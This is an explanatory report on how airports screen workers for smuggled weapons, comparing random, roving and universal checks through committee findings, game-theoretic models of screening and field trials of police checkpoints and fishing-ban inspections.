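After a gun-smuggling case at Atlanta's airport in 2014, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson ordered more worker checks, and the TSA's physical screenings rose from 2.1 million in 2014 to 12.9 million in 2015. The committee staff said that nobody had shown them data that the checks worked. They worried that officers were focusing on screening large numbers of people instead of on deterrence and surprise.

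Even the higher figure was small relative to the workforce. The committee staff put the number of airport workers at about 900,000. If each of them enters a secure area once a day, 250 days a year, they make 225 million entries, of which the TSA screened about 1 percent in 2014 and 6 percent in 2015. The true shares were probably lower, because many workers enter several times a day. Using GAO's later count of 1.8 million workers would also halve these shares.

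In the Atlanta case, according to the committee staff, a Delta Air Lines employee smuggled 153 firearms, including AK-47 assault weapons, onto 17 flights to New York during 2014. Random checks should work best against repeated smuggling like this, because each trip adds another chance of being caught. If each flight required one trip through a staff door, and a check always found the guns, a 20 percent chance of a check on each trip would give the smuggler about a 2 percent chance of getting through all 17 (0.8 to the 17th power). Under these assumptions, if warnings cut the chance of a check to 2 percent, his chance of getting through would rise to 71 percent. At the national average chance of a check for 2014, just under 1 percent, it would be about 85 percent.

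A check doesn't always find the guns. TSA officers at passenger checkpoints failed to stop prohibited items 95 percent of the time in covert tests by the inspector general, according to results the press obtained in 2015. If officers at staff doors did as badly, a 20 percent chance of meeting a check would mean a 1 percent chance of getting caught. The committee staff recommended covert tests of the worker checks too, and wanted airports and airlines to see the results.

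The best random screening the staff saw was at an unnamed airport, where the security director sent the airport's own police to randomly chosen doors at different times to add to the TSA's checks. The police did not try to screen as many people as possible. This fits the turn-back example well, but the staff judged the scheme by watching it and published no figures on what it caught or deterred. A later section covers field experiments that measured how people respond when checks rotate.

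The committee staff reported that 88 percent of US airports had also reduced their number of access points, removing about 500 in all. Having fewer doors makes roving checks more effective without adding staff. If the airport in the example closes five of its ten doors, the same two teams cover 40 percent of the entrances instead of 20 percent. However, the remaining doors get busier, and some workers have to walk farther.

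### Should airports screen every worker?

The other way to defeat warnings is to put a check at every door, so that knowing where the officers are doesn't help employees avoid them. Soon after the 2007 case, Orlando began to screen all employees with direct access to aircraft. By early 2017, according to the committee staff, Miami, Orlando and Atlanta were the only US airports that screened all workers and their belongings before they entered secure areas.

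Most airports and airlines opposed universal screening. They argued that random, targeted checks deter insiders better, because workers can plan around a check they see every day. This argument has some merit, but knowing about a fixed check is less useful than knowing about a roving one. A worker who learns where a roving team is can avoid the search altogether, whereas one who learns how a fixed checkpoint works still has to get a gun past the metal detector or find a route that doesn't go through a staff door.

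Items can reach the secure area without going through an employee checkpoint. Officials told the inspector general's staff that someone could throw a bag over a perimeter fence, and one said he had seen a person try. Baggage belts at some airports run between public and secure areas. Caterers and shops at large airports receive hundreds of deliveries a day, and cargo buildings often form part of the boundary. In 1999, federal agencies obtained 58 indictments over a drug-smuggling operation at Miami's airport that relied on baggage handlers and catering staff. Many workers also need knives, blowtorches or other dangerous tools for their jobs, and an airport official said many employees already had what they needed inside to bring down an aircraft.

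The DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that universal screening was feasible but not realistic at the time, because weaknesses would remain however much the airports spent. It cited a JetBlue baggage handler at Orlando who was arrested in August 2007 after agreeing, in a conversation with an undercover informant, to smuggle guns to Puerto Rico. According to press reports, he then showed agents how easily he could get guns past the airport's security, months after the stricter screening had begun.

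This argument is weaker than it looks. A smuggler can use a fence or a catering truck just as easily whichever kind of check the staff doors have, so these routes don't favour one kind over the other. They limit what an airport gains by spending more on its doors. The extra money might do more good on catering trucks if a smuggler can easily switch to them. But if switching requires an accomplice at the catering company, securing the doors has already made his job harder and riskier.

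#### What universal screening costs

Estimates of the cost of full worker screening differ widely. Two major airports that committee staff visited each spent less than $3.5 million a year to run it. Orlando estimated $5.6 million in initial costs and $1 million to $3 million a year after that. In 2020, the TSA estimated that universal screening nationwide would cost at least $2.9 billion up front and $2.5 billion a year.

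These figures are hard to reconcile. If all of the roughly 450 US commercial airports spent $3.5 million a year, which would be far too much for the small ones, the total would be about $1.6 billion. Part of the difference may be that some airports have more terminals and doors than the two the staff visited. Screening by federal officers may also cost more than screening by contractors. The committee staff complained that airports, airlines and the TSA had not produced solid evidence that the cost was prohibitive, and that the industry mostly opposed even studying it.

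Screening every employee can also cause delays. After September 2001, one airport closed its staff doors and sent all employees through the passenger checkpoints, then reopened some of the doors because the passenger queues had become too long. Some workers cross between the public and secure areas many times in a shift, and under universal screening they are searched each time they re-enter the secure area. At a small airport, where the same person may check in passengers and then load their bags, losing a few minutes at each crossing could delay a flight.

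#### The 2008 pilot

To try to settle the matter, Congress gave the TSA $15 million to compare universal screening with the alternatives. From May to July 2008, three airports tested universal screening and four tested other methods, including random checks meant to cover 20 percent of the workers who entered each day. The Homeland Security Institute, a federally funded research centre, analysed the results and concluded that random screening was more cost-effective because it cost less and seemed "roughly" as good at finding contraband.

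The institute warned that the pilot "was not a robust experiment", and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) found it unclear which method was more cost-effective. Seven airports out of about 450 took part, and they used different equipment and procedures. The pilot had no proper baseline for comparison. Only two airports screened every worker throughout, and neither was in the TSA's category for the largest and busiest airports. A third, which was in that category, screened every worker only at certain places and for limited periods. The TSA and the institute had also written no plan for analysing the data.

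The institute estimated that universal screening would cost between $5.7 billion and $14.9 billion nationally in the first year, and enhanced random screening between $1.8 billion and $6.6 billion. The ranges overlap, and neither includes the cost of longer waits for workers or major building work.

The amount of contraband the pilot found is also hard to interpret. If workers behaved the same way under both methods, universal screening should have found about five times as much as a random 20 percent check. If it found a similar amount, workers may have left prohibited items at home because they knew they would be searched, which would be a success. Under random screening, a low count could mean that workers left the items at home or carried them through another door. The count alone can't show which happened, but door logs and covert tests could have helped.

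GAO also found that the TSA did not track what percentage of workers it screened under ADASP. Agency officials said they lacked the resources. Without that figure, nobody could tell whether the roving teams came close to the 20 percent rate used in the pilot, or how many smugglers they encountered.

### The federal rule since 2023

For years the TSA's own roving teams did most of the random screening of airport workers. In April 2023 the agency ordered the largest airports to do it themselves, through a change to their security programmes known as the National Amendment. Airports had to randomly screen workers and their belongings at entrances to certain secure areas, and to buy and use equipment that detects explosives. An airport could count its existing checks if they covered the required doors, met the minimum standard and included some randomness. Security Magazine notes that the TSA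 treats the exact requirements as sensitive and has not made them public.

When the TSA proposed the plan in October 2020, 170 airport operators sent comments, along with their trade associations, and nearly all had concerns. Many said the TSA should do the screening. After the rule took effect in September 2023, several cities and other airport operators, along with a trade association, challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

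The challengers won on 22 August 2025, though not on the merits of random screening. In *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration*, Chief Judge Srinivasan (2025) wrote for the court that the TSA had broken the law by asking only airport operators for comments. It should have asked the public, including the workers who would be searched and might have had useful comments. The court struck down the rule but delayed the effect of its decision because of the security risk. The rule stays in force until the TSA properly adopts a new one or tells the court that none is needed.

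That October the TSA told airports it would write a new rule. In the meantime, according to the American Association of Airport Executives' *Security Policy Alert* (2025), airports had to keep the worker screening they had in place on the day of the judgment. They could pause anything with a later start date, including the explosives-detection equipment due in April 2026. The association had lobbied against the equipment requirement for years, saying it was costly and duplicated what the TSA already had.

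Public comment could improve a screening rule, because workers know which doors cause queues and which checks people ignore. But the more precisely a published rule describes where and how often airports must screen, the easier it is to plan around. The TSA had told the court that it would probably refuse to disclose such details anyway. The court did not need to resolve this tension between getting workers' advice and keeping the details secret.

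Some airports have gone beyond the federal minimum. *Considerations for Full Employee Screening at Airports* (Houston, Kair and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with staff at 26 US airports. Of the 17 in the largest category, nine screened nearly all workers, five did only the random screening that the TSA requires, and three had full screening in some places but not others. Only one of the nine smaller airports had full screening, although four more planned to introduce it with new or renovated terminals. The sample is small and may not be typical, but full screening is no longer confined to the three airports that the House committee staff counted in 2017.

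"Full" screening in this survey still has exceptions, such as police officers and emergency crews on a call. Initial costs ranged from several million dollars at smaller operations to more than $25 million at one major airport. Old terminals often lack the space, power or data connections for a checkpoint at each staff door, so airports prefer to add checkpoints during construction. One major airline runs 54 worker checkpoints of its own at 15 airports.

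Most of the airports with full screening adopted it after a security incident, there or elsewhere, and few did a formal risk assessment first. The cases that influenced them included Atlanta and a federal sting at Dallas-Fort Worth between 2016 and 2018. In the sting, airline employees used their access to carry what they believed was methamphetamine onto flights, and a supervisor agreed to transport what he thought were plastic explosives.

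Investigators uncovered the Dallas scheme by running it themselves. A tip exposed the Orlando case of March 2007, and an informant exposed the baggage handler there that August. Random checks at staff doors caught none of these men. This is only weak evidence against such checks, because the cases come from reports about failures and, as with Quiet Skies, leave out anyone who was deterred.

Houston and colleagues also found that airports increasingly use door records, which show how many workers pass through, to decide where to put checkpoints and how many staff to assign. This makes sense for an airport that plans to screen at every door, but it could send roving teams back to the busy entrances that the House committee staff criticised. For an airport that relies on roving teams, the records would be more useful for showing which doors workers choose when a team is elsewhere.

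Hartsfield-Jackson Atlanta International Airport's March notice, *Aviation Worker Screening* (2026), describes the aim of screening as creating an expectation that every worker with access to secure areas "could be inspected for prohibited items each workday". Workers who do not comply can lose their badges, and with them their access to those areas.

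## How should checks be spread when people respond to them?

An airport with two roving teams and ten staff doors has to decide how often to send a team to each door, knowing that smugglers will notice any pattern. Economists and computer scientists study such decisions as *Stackelberg security games*. The defender first sets the probability of a check at each place. The attacker observes those probabilities and then picks his best option.

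A smaller case has one team and two doors. Door A leads to the aircraft, and getting a gun through it is worth 1 to a smuggler. Door B leads to a storeroom and is worth 0.6. If the team always stands at A, he uses B and gets 0.6. If the team tosses a coin each morning to choose a door, he uses A, gets through half the time and expects 0.5. The airport does best by sending the team to A on 62.5 percent of days. Each door is then worth 0.375 to him (1 × 0.375 at A and 0.6 × 0.625 at B). Sending the team to either door more often would make the other worth more than that.

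### Which parts of a plan can be public?

The smuggler in this example already knows the 62.5 percent figure, so leaking it does no harm, but the team's location each day must stay secret. If he could learn it each morning, he would always use the other door, and his expected payoff would double to 0.75. The phone warnings among airport workers did this kind of damage because they revealed the team's location while workers could still turn back.

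A secret fixed plan can sometimes catch more smugglers than a random one. Suppose again that two of the ten doors handle half of all entries, and that the airport secretly keeps both teams there. A smuggler who doesn't know this, and who uses the doors like everyone else, has a 50 percent chance of meeting a team, compared with 20 percent if the teams chose doors at random. But a smuggler who knows the plan can always avoid the teams, so it works better than random placement only if more than 40 percent of smugglers don't know it. People who walk past those doors every day would probably work it out within weeks. Under the random plan, a smuggler would still have a 20 percent chance of meeting a team, however long he had watched.

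When the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, the minimax theorem from game theory implies that the best probabilities for each check are the same whether or not the attacker can see them, so a defender who uses them loses nothing if they leak.

### A model with two tiers

The same reasoning shows how far apart two tiers should be. Suppose a share s of people are in the trusted tier, where the detection probability is T. Everyone else faces a higher probability, O. The budget fixes the average detection probability at D:

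s × T + (1 − s) × O = D

An attacker values success at 1 and must spend c, measured on the same scale, to get into the trusted lane. He expects a payoff of 1 − O in the ordinary lane and 1 − T − c in the trusted lane, and he chooses the lane with the larger payoff.

If the gap between O and T is smaller than c, joining isn't worth the trouble. He stays in the ordinary lane, so moving more resources there hurts him. Once the gap exceeds c he joins, and each further cut in trusted screening helps him. The best gap is therefore exactly c, which gives

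T = D − (1 − s) × c

O = D + s × c

and leaves him with 1 − D − s × c. Uniform checks would leave him with 1 − D, so the best tiers cut his payoff by s times c.

The table uses s = 0.8 and D = 0.3, so every row costs the screeners the same.

| Scheme | Cost of joining | Detection in trusted tier | Detection in ordinary tier | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform checks | – | 30% | 30% | 0.70 |
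| Best tiers | 0.20 | 26% | 46% | 0.54 |
| Best tiers | 0.05 | 29% | 34% | 0.66 |
| Tiers too far apart | 0.05 | 15% | 90% | 0.80 |

With the tiers in the last row, an attacker can give up 0.05 to avoid the ordinary lane, and he ends up better off than if there were no tiers. Someone watching only the ordinary lane would miss this, because screeners there catch nine attackers in ten. When c = 0.05, tiering beats uniform checks only if the gap between the lanes is less than c / (1 − s), which is 25 points.

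For an insider who is already in the trusted tier, c is zero and any gap helps him. The tiers that cut an outsider's payoff to 0.54 raise the insider's from 0.70 to 0.74. Tiering still lowers the average attacker's payoff if the gap is no larger than an outsider's c and the share of attackers already in the trusted tier is smaller than s. The second condition means that trusted people must be less likely than average to be attackers, which is not a demanding requirement for a vetting process.

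Groups make the condition harder to meet because a group needs only one trusted member. Suppose vetting leaves each attacker with a 50 percent chance of already being trusted. If the members' chances are independent, a group of two has a 75 percent chance of including a trusted member, which is still below the 80 percent limit. A group of three has an 88 percent chance, which exceeds the limit, so the tiers do more harm than good. As in the Carnival Booth method, the group chooses the member who gets the lighter check, but it does so without trial runs.

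#### What the model assumes

The attacker in the model knows both detection rates, attacks once and loses nothing if screeners catch him. If being caught were as bad for him as success is good, the best gap would be half of c. The model also assumes that screeners can shift effort between tiers without changing the average detection rate. Under the search formula that Jackson and colleagues borrowed, however, cutting detection in the trusted tier to 15 percent would free enough effort for only 68 percent detection in the ordinary tier, instead of 90 percent.

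The hardest number to find is c, the attacker's cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Waiting in Queue* gave the PreCheck fee as $85 for five years, which would hardly discourage someone planning to attack an aircraft. Most of c has to come from the risk that the background check exposes him.

Making the tier harder to enter also puts off honest people. *Two-stage security screening strategies in the face of strategic applicants* (Song and Zhuang, 2015) models a screener whose honest and dangerous applicants both decide whether to apply. Tighter screening deters dangerous applicants, but the congestion it causes can also drive away honest ones. In the two-tier model, this would lower membership, s. Raising c from 0.05 to 0.20 quadruples the benefit of tiering if membership stays at 80 percent. If membership falls to 20 percent, the benefit is no larger than before, because s × c is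 0.04 in both cases.

The best vetting therefore mainly burdens attackers. A criminal record check is little trouble for an honest applicant, whereas a higher fee or a longer form burdens everyone equally.

*Modeling Precheck Parallel Screening Process in the Face of Strategic Applicants*, a later paper by Song and Zhuang, allows for screening errors and for applicants who lack full information. In its model, an adversary doesn't apply if the screening is strong enough or the benefits of membership are small enough. This agrees with the simpler model, in which the attacker compares c with the gap.

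### How much of the checking should be random?

A secret profile also creates tiers, and people have to probe it to get into the tier that is checked less. The best split between profile-based and random checks therefore depends on how hard probing is.

In the Carnival Booth example, staff can search 8 percent of passengers, and a profile that selects 6 percent flags half of all attackers. Suppose the share of attackers flagged rises in proportion to the share of passengers the profile selects, and a group considers the effort of probing as bad as a 5-percentage-point drop in its chance of success. The best split then selects 1.2 percent of passengers by profile and 6.8 percent at random. An attacker who doesn't probe faces a 33.4 percent chance of detection. Probing lowers that to 28.4 percent, but the effort offsets the 5-point gain. With random selection alone, the chance of detection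 would be 29 percent.

If people could probe the system without effort or risk, the best plan would be to make every selection at random. Airport staff doors come close to this case, because workers can probe them almost that easily. Where probing is difficult, a larger share of checks should be based on a profile.

*An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan, 2010) examines a system in which officers inspect by hand everyone the profile flags and send the rest through a screening device. It reports supporters' claims that profiling lowers costs, improves detection, makes the devices' signals more reliable and inconveniences ordinary passengers less. However, profiling can also make those signals less reliable. If the profile diverts half of all attackers away from the device, an alarm there is only about half as likely to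 be caused by a real attacker, and officers have more reason to let people through.

A companion study, *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security*, models attackers who can change their attributes and behaviour to fool the profile. It compares two profiling arrangements with a system without profiling, in which everyone passes through a device and officers inspect only those who set it off. An attacker who can easily change whatever the profile measures is like one with a low c, so a profile built on details of ticket purchases should be easier to defeat than one built on a long travel history.

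*Passenger Profiling, Imperfect Screening, and Airport Security* finds that improving detection, for example with better equipment, always reduces overall crime. It also finds that improving targeting reduces crime in the group the police target but may not reduce it overall.

#### Searching in proportion to suspicion

Press showed that even when risk scores are perfectly accurate, searching people in strict proportion to suspicion finds the offender no faster than ignoring the scores. That comparison also changes once offenders respond. In this example, one of 100 people is the offender, and ten of the 100 are each nine times as likely to be the offender as any of the other 90. The screener again keeps no record of those already cleared. The table gives the average number of searches needed to find the offender. In the last column, a group has learned the scores and given the job to someone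 with a low score.

| Chance of selection | Offender doesn't react | Group uses a low scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone | 100 | 100 |
| Proportional to square root of suspicion | 80 | 120 |
| Proportional to suspicion | 100 | 180 |

Selecting people in proportion to suspicion gives a group the most to gain from using someone else. The square-root rule saves 20 searches if nobody reacts but adds 20 if the group does. Equal selection is the only rule here that the group can't exploit.

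Press also considers a screener who searches each person once, from most to least suspicious. That screener would need 30.5 searches on average in this example. A screener with no risk scores who searched everyone once in random order would need 50.5. Remembering who has already passed saves more searches here than knowing the scores. Memory is less useful against smugglers, since someone who passed one search can bring a gun the next time.

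Press adjusts the rule to account for searches that miss what they are looking for. The chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of the ratio of suspicion to the probability that a search succeeds. If a search is half as likely to succeed on one of two equally suspicious people, that person should be searched about 1.4 times as often. A screener who sticks to the people who are easiest to check would search that person less often than the other.

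### Computing a plan for a real checkpoint

Airports have many flights, machines and kinds of threat, so nobody can work out the best probabilities by hand. Working with the TSA, Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) developed the *threat screening game* for this problem in *One Size Does Not Fit All*. At the time, the agency was planning a system called DARMS, which would base each passenger's screening on their risk level and flight.

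The screener in the game puts passengers into categories, such as low-risk passengers on a particular flight, and decides how often passengers in each category go through each combination of machines. Suppose 3 in 10 passengers in one category get a combination that detects a certain weapon 80 percent of the time, and the other 7 get one that detects it 20 percent of the time. An attacker in that category carrying that weapon has a 38 percent chance of being detected (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2).

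The attacker sees these probabilities and chooses an hour, a weapon and a category to pose as. His choice of category is limited. Someone the TSA rates as high risk, for instance, can pick a different flight but can't give himself a low-risk rating. The screener doesn't know which kind of attacker is coming and can only estimate how likely each kind is. A computer then looks for the plan that makes the attackers' best options worth as little to them as possible, on average.

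Machine capacity limits the plan. In one small example, nine passengers arrive and two types of machine can each handle six people. That makes twelve places, so at most three passengers can go through both types. The plan must specify how often each category of passenger gets one of those three double checks.

The fastest way to calculate a screening plan works with averages, so it may assign 2.8 people from some category to a particular machine. A checkpoint can often achieve such an average by using different schedules on different days, but sometimes no set of schedules produces all the averages at once. Brown and colleagues prove that finding the best workable plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their own method searches for workable plans near the ideal averages, and in their tests it matched the theoretical upper limit on performance.

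They also compared three ways of grouping passengers: all together, by risk level, and by risk level and flight. The finest grouping gave the best results, because the coarser ones protected some flights well and left others exposed. But the comparison used computer-generated games with random flight values and no real passengers or attackers, so it is weak evidence of how much safer an airport would become.

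*Solving Online Threat Screening Games* (2019) criticizes earlier models for fixing the plan for a whole hour and assuming that passengers arrive at a rate that leaves no machine idle. If half the passengers turn up in the last ten minutes, staff have to let the queue grow or abandon the plan. An attacker who can predict the rush could choose to arrive during it. *Cyber Threat Screening Using a Queuing-Based Game-Theoretic Approach* (2019) studies a similar game on computer networks, in which an administrator screens service requests while an attacker tries to use up the system's capacity, so the queue itself is the target.

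Attackers may also adapt between checks. *Sequential Strategic Screening* compares requiring people to pass several automated tests at once with giving them the tests one after another. In a sequence, an applicant can adjust to pass the first test and then adjust again for the second, without ever meeting both standards at the same time. A trusted tier has the same weakness if it vets people once and never rechecks what they were vetted for. Repeating the earlier test later would make this kind of evasion harder.

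#### What can anyone measure?

Police have used security games in practice. From 2007, the Los Angeles airport police used a program called ARMOR to draw up random schedules for checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols in its terminals. Related software helped assign federal air marshals to flights.

ARMOR's developers could use the payoffs in their own model to calculate how its schedules would perform against a rational attacker, compared with simpler schedules. They could also see whether the police found the schedules usable. Neither test measures how many attacks ARMOR prevented. As with Quiet Skies, attacks are too rare to estimate that number from the record. Covert testers could provide better evidence by watching the patrols for a few weeks and then trying to predict where the next one would be.

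### When it helps to announce the checks

Secrecy about where the checks are can hurt the defender, unlike in the cases so far, because thinly spread secret checks may deter nobody. Suppose drivers slow down only if speeding carries at least a 20 percent chance of a ticket, and the police have enough patrols to create a 10 percent chance along the whole road. If they spread the patrols evenly, everyone speeds. If they announce that all the patrols will be on one half of the road, the chance on that half rises to 20 percent and drivers slow down there. With enough patrols for a 25 percent chance everywhere, the police should say nothing about location, because drivers already slow down along the whole road.

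In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) applies this argument to school exams. Pupils who find learning difficult may give up if the exam could cover anything, so teachers do better to announce exactly what it will cover.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, work out when it is best to concentrate checks. They imagine 100 citizens, half of whom would never commit a crime. The other half would commit one unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two groups apart. If they check people at random, nobody is certain of being caught and 50 people commit crimes. Suppose instead that half of each group have brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. No one with brown eyes commits a crime, so the number of people who commit crimes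 falls to 25.

In Eeckhout and colleagues' general model, a person commits a crime if the benefit exceeds the probability of a check times the penalty. The best way to spread checks depends on how the crime rate changes with that probability. If the first few checks reduce crime most and each later one does less, the police should check everyone with the same probability. If checks achieve little until the probability is high, the police should concentrate them on some people. They never need more than two groups, one with a high probability of being checked and one with a low probability. The low probability need not be zero, and Eeckhout and colleagues criticise Lazear's version for assuming that it is.

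These results depend on people being unable to change groups, as when the groups are based on eye colour. In the two-tier model, this is like making c so high that nobody would switch tiers.

Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory on radar checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders. The police announced a stretch of highway, typically 30 to 40 km long, and a six-hour period. They didn't reveal the direction or the exact place, and they hid the radar so drivers couldn't brake for it and then speed up. On one highway, an announcement raised a driver's estimated chance of passing a radar from under 2 percent to about 24 percent. Speeding fell by between 2 and 19 percent, depending on the road and the statistical method.

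Drivers had little reason to avoid these checks. Slowing down by 20 km/h added about three minutes over the whole stretch, while avoiding the checks meant taking a country road with traffic lights or travelling at a different time of day. A worker carrying a gun into an airport can't comply as easily, and the next door may be a minute's walk away. If the airport announced which doors it would check, smugglers would use the others. Announcing a day when it would search everyone at every door would work better, but a smuggler could wait until the day after.

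The aims differ as well. A traffic police force wants to reduce the total number of speeders, so it can accept few checks on some roads if that total falls. An airport worried about a bomb has to guard against a single attacker who finds the weakest place. If it announced a crackdown in some places, the attacker would learn which others were left open.

### Should the equipment be secret?

Governments often keep the details of screening equipment secret, reasonably assuming that attackers would find them useful. The Secure 1000, a full-body X-ray scanner that US airports used between 2009 and 2013, shows the risk of relying on secrecy. Patringenaru (2014), in *Researchers Find Security Flaws in Backscatter X-ray Scanners*, reports that a team from three American universities bought a government-surplus machine on eBay and studied it in a laboratory. The team hid guns and imitation plastic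 explosive from the scanner. They could also alter its software to show the operator an all-clear image when there was something to find.

Hovav Shacham, one of the researchers, said the designers seemed to have assumed that attackers would never have a machine to practise on. The official evaluation had taken place in secret, without independent experts. Secrecy kept the flaws from people who might have reported them, but anyone with enough money could still buy a scanner online.

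Secrecy still has value because it can delay attackers. The researchers had expertise and a laboratory, and they didn't claim that any attacker had done the same while the scanners were in airports. If an attacker needs a year to uncover a secret flaw, the airport has a year to fix it, provided someone on the airport's side knows about it. The delay is shorter for insiders who work with the scanner.

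Shacham wanted rigorous public testing, which is common in computer security, to replace or supplement secret testing. Publishing a flaw is riskier when the owner can't fix it quickly, and the team's suggested changes to screening procedures could reduce the scanner's blind spots but not remove them. The researchers told the Department of Homeland Security and the manufacturer in May 2014 and published in August. Airports had removed the scanners the year before over privacy concerns, but the machines were going to jails, courthouses and other government buildings. Publication gave staff there a chance to learn what the scanners could miss.

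## What happens when people learn the inspection pattern?

The models in the last section assume that rule-breakers already know how often inspectors check each place. In practice they have to learn this, and economists have studied how drivers, fish sellers and local governments do so. Traffic and fishing violations are common enough for researchers to measure the effects of different checks, which is almost impossible with attacks on aircraft.

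### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

Police in Rajasthan, a state in northern India, hardly ever checked for drunk drivers before 2010. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial of drunk-driving checkpoints there in 2010 and 2011. In the trial, 75 police stations held checkpoints at one fixed place, 72 rotated them among three places, and 76 held none.

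The chief of each station ranked the three best spots for catching drunk drivers. Fixed checkpoints were always at the best spot, on the best day of the week where possible. Rotating checkpoints, a kind of roving check, moved among all three spots on random days. Both kinds ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three nights a week, for one to three months. Officers stopped about 13 percent of passing vehicles and breath-tested drivers who seemed drunk. The police impounded the vehicle of anyone who failed, and the driver usually paid a fine of 2,000 rupees.

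Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 35 percent over the campaign and the 90 days after it, compared with stations with no checkpoints. The estimated reduction for fixed checkpoints was 8 percent, which could easily be chance. A typical station had about one night accident a month, so rotation prevented roughly one every three months.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Night deaths fell by an estimated 36 percent with rotating checkpoints and 22 percent with fixed ones, but chance could explain the difference. The paper's abstract reports that rotating checkpoints reduced accidents by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent, but in the body these figures are averages for both kinds of checkpoint.

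#### Where the drivers went

Police at fixed checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers as the weeks passed. They caught an average of 1.3 a night, and that number fell by about 0.1 with each week of checking, so over a ten-week campaign it would fall by about one. The number barely changed at rotating checkpoints. Drivers were probably taking other roads to avoid the fixed checkpoints rather than giving up drunk driving, because accidents nearby hardly fell.

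Sober drivers seem to have avoided the checkpoints too. Drunk drivers made up only 2 or 3 percent of traffic on the checked roads, and traffic there fell by much more than that. Some people may have been avoiding the delay, like airport workers who turn away from a queue, and others may have had no licence.

In the week after the campaign, the police held one last check at the second-best spot in each area. They caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers where checkpoints had rotated than where there had been none. Where checkpoints had stayed on the main road, they caught 32 percent fewer, even though they had never checked the second-best spot before. If drunk drivers had simply moved to other roads, the police would have caught more of them there. However, the 32 percent estimate is imprecise, and only 109 stations carried out the last check.

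Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which drivers learn from the checkpoints they meet. They estimate that drivers initially expected to meet the police during a crackdown on 14.5 percent of nights on the main road, 12 percent on the second road and 6 percent on the third. A driver who met a checkpoint on the main road would therefore think the second road was risky too, but would be willing to try the third. This is plausible, since the spot on the third road was usually quieter and seldom near a police station. But in areas with fixed checkpoints the police never checked the third road, so nobody saw how many drunk drivers were on it.

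Some drivers may have changed their hours instead. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary from the research network that helped fund the trial, reports that daytime accidents rose by nearly 10 percent under rotating checkpoints. The 2024 paper estimates a rise of about 6 percent, which chance could explain. Most accidents happen by day, so if the 6 percent rise is real, it offsets almost half of the reduction in night accidents from rotation.

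Airport workers phoned one another about roving teams, but these drivers seem to have learned mainly from their own encounters. If news had spread quickly, the police would have caught far fewer people in the first few days after each checkpoint. Banerjee and colleagues looked for such a drop over three days and did not find a strong one.

#### When fixed checks work

Rotation was best in Rajasthan partly because drivers began with little experience of checkpoints. Banerjee and colleagues used their model to find the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints over 120 days. Given drivers' initial beliefs, the best plan was to spread the checkpoints over 100 days and hold 60 percent of them away from the main road. This would reduce drunk driving by 67 percent, or 72 percent if the police announced the campaign had begun.

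For drivers who already knew how such campaigns worked, the best plan was almost the reverse. It was to hold all 20 checkpoints within 20 days and put 90 percent of them on the main road, which would cut drunk driving by 97 percent. The crackdown would mainly show people that enforcement had started. Without the other 10 percent of the checkpoints, drivers would know that the other roads were free of checkpoints. These figures come from simulations that depend on how strongly drivers dislike meeting the police, and the data provide little information about that.

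Evidence from the United States also suggests that checkpoints can work even when drivers can find out where they are. Many American police forces announce in advance where and when they will hold them, but some drivers won't have read the announcement, and others may have no convenient way round. Matsuzawa (2025), in *The Deterrent Effect of Targeted and Salient Police Enforcement*, studied state laws that ban such checkpoints and found that deaths related to drink or drugs rose by 12.4 percent in the first five years after a ban. The study compares having checkpoints with having none, so it doesn't contradict the finding that rotation works better.

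### Learning what inspectors overlook

Rotation is less useful when people can keep breaking the rule in front of the inspector. Chile bans catching and selling Pacific hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish breed. In 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service to test different ways of enforcing the ban at street markets (*Slippery Fish*, 2022).

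Chilean fish sellers work in groups that move together between markets on different days of the week. The trial covered all 106 groups in five central regions outside the capital. Inspectors visited 83 of them, 39 on a regular timetable and 44 on days that the researchers varied at random. The researchers also randomly assigned groups to one or two visits a week. Inspectors confiscated illegal fish and fined the seller $200, about two weeks' earnings.

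The inspectors' records would have missed any sales that the sellers hid. So the researchers sent mystery shoppers, mostly women aged 40 to 50 like the typical customer, to try to buy hake. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls in September, and nobody told them which markets the inspectors were targeting.

Sales fell during the month even where no inspectors came, so the effect of inspections is the additional fall. The share of stalls selling hake in any form fell by an extra 19 percentage points where visits were unpredictable and by an extra 6 points where they followed a regular timetable. The 6-point fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance.

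Sellers who knew the timetable could sell hake at one market and follow the rules at another. The same seller was more likely to offer hake at markets inspectors had not visited and on weekdays when they had not come. Some sellers closed their stalls at the targeted market. This evidence is weaker than the randomized comparison because the fisheries service chose which of a group's markets to visit, but it is consistent with the failure of the regular timetable.

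Sellers also learned to get through an inspection. Some kept fresh hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many sellers admitted to the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell hake as frozen.

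These tricks were rare in the first week. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected groups were using one of them, and after a fourth inspection almost all were. In markets more than 10 km from any inspected group, the shoppers found no hiding or freezing after inspections began. Within 10 km, about 4 percent of uninspected sellers hid or froze their hake, so word had probably spread.

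Inspections cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 18 percentage points, but the share selling hake in any form fell by only 13 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The campaign would therefore have looked more effective to an inspector than it was, because hidden sales harm the fish population as much as open ones.

#### Can more checks make things worse?

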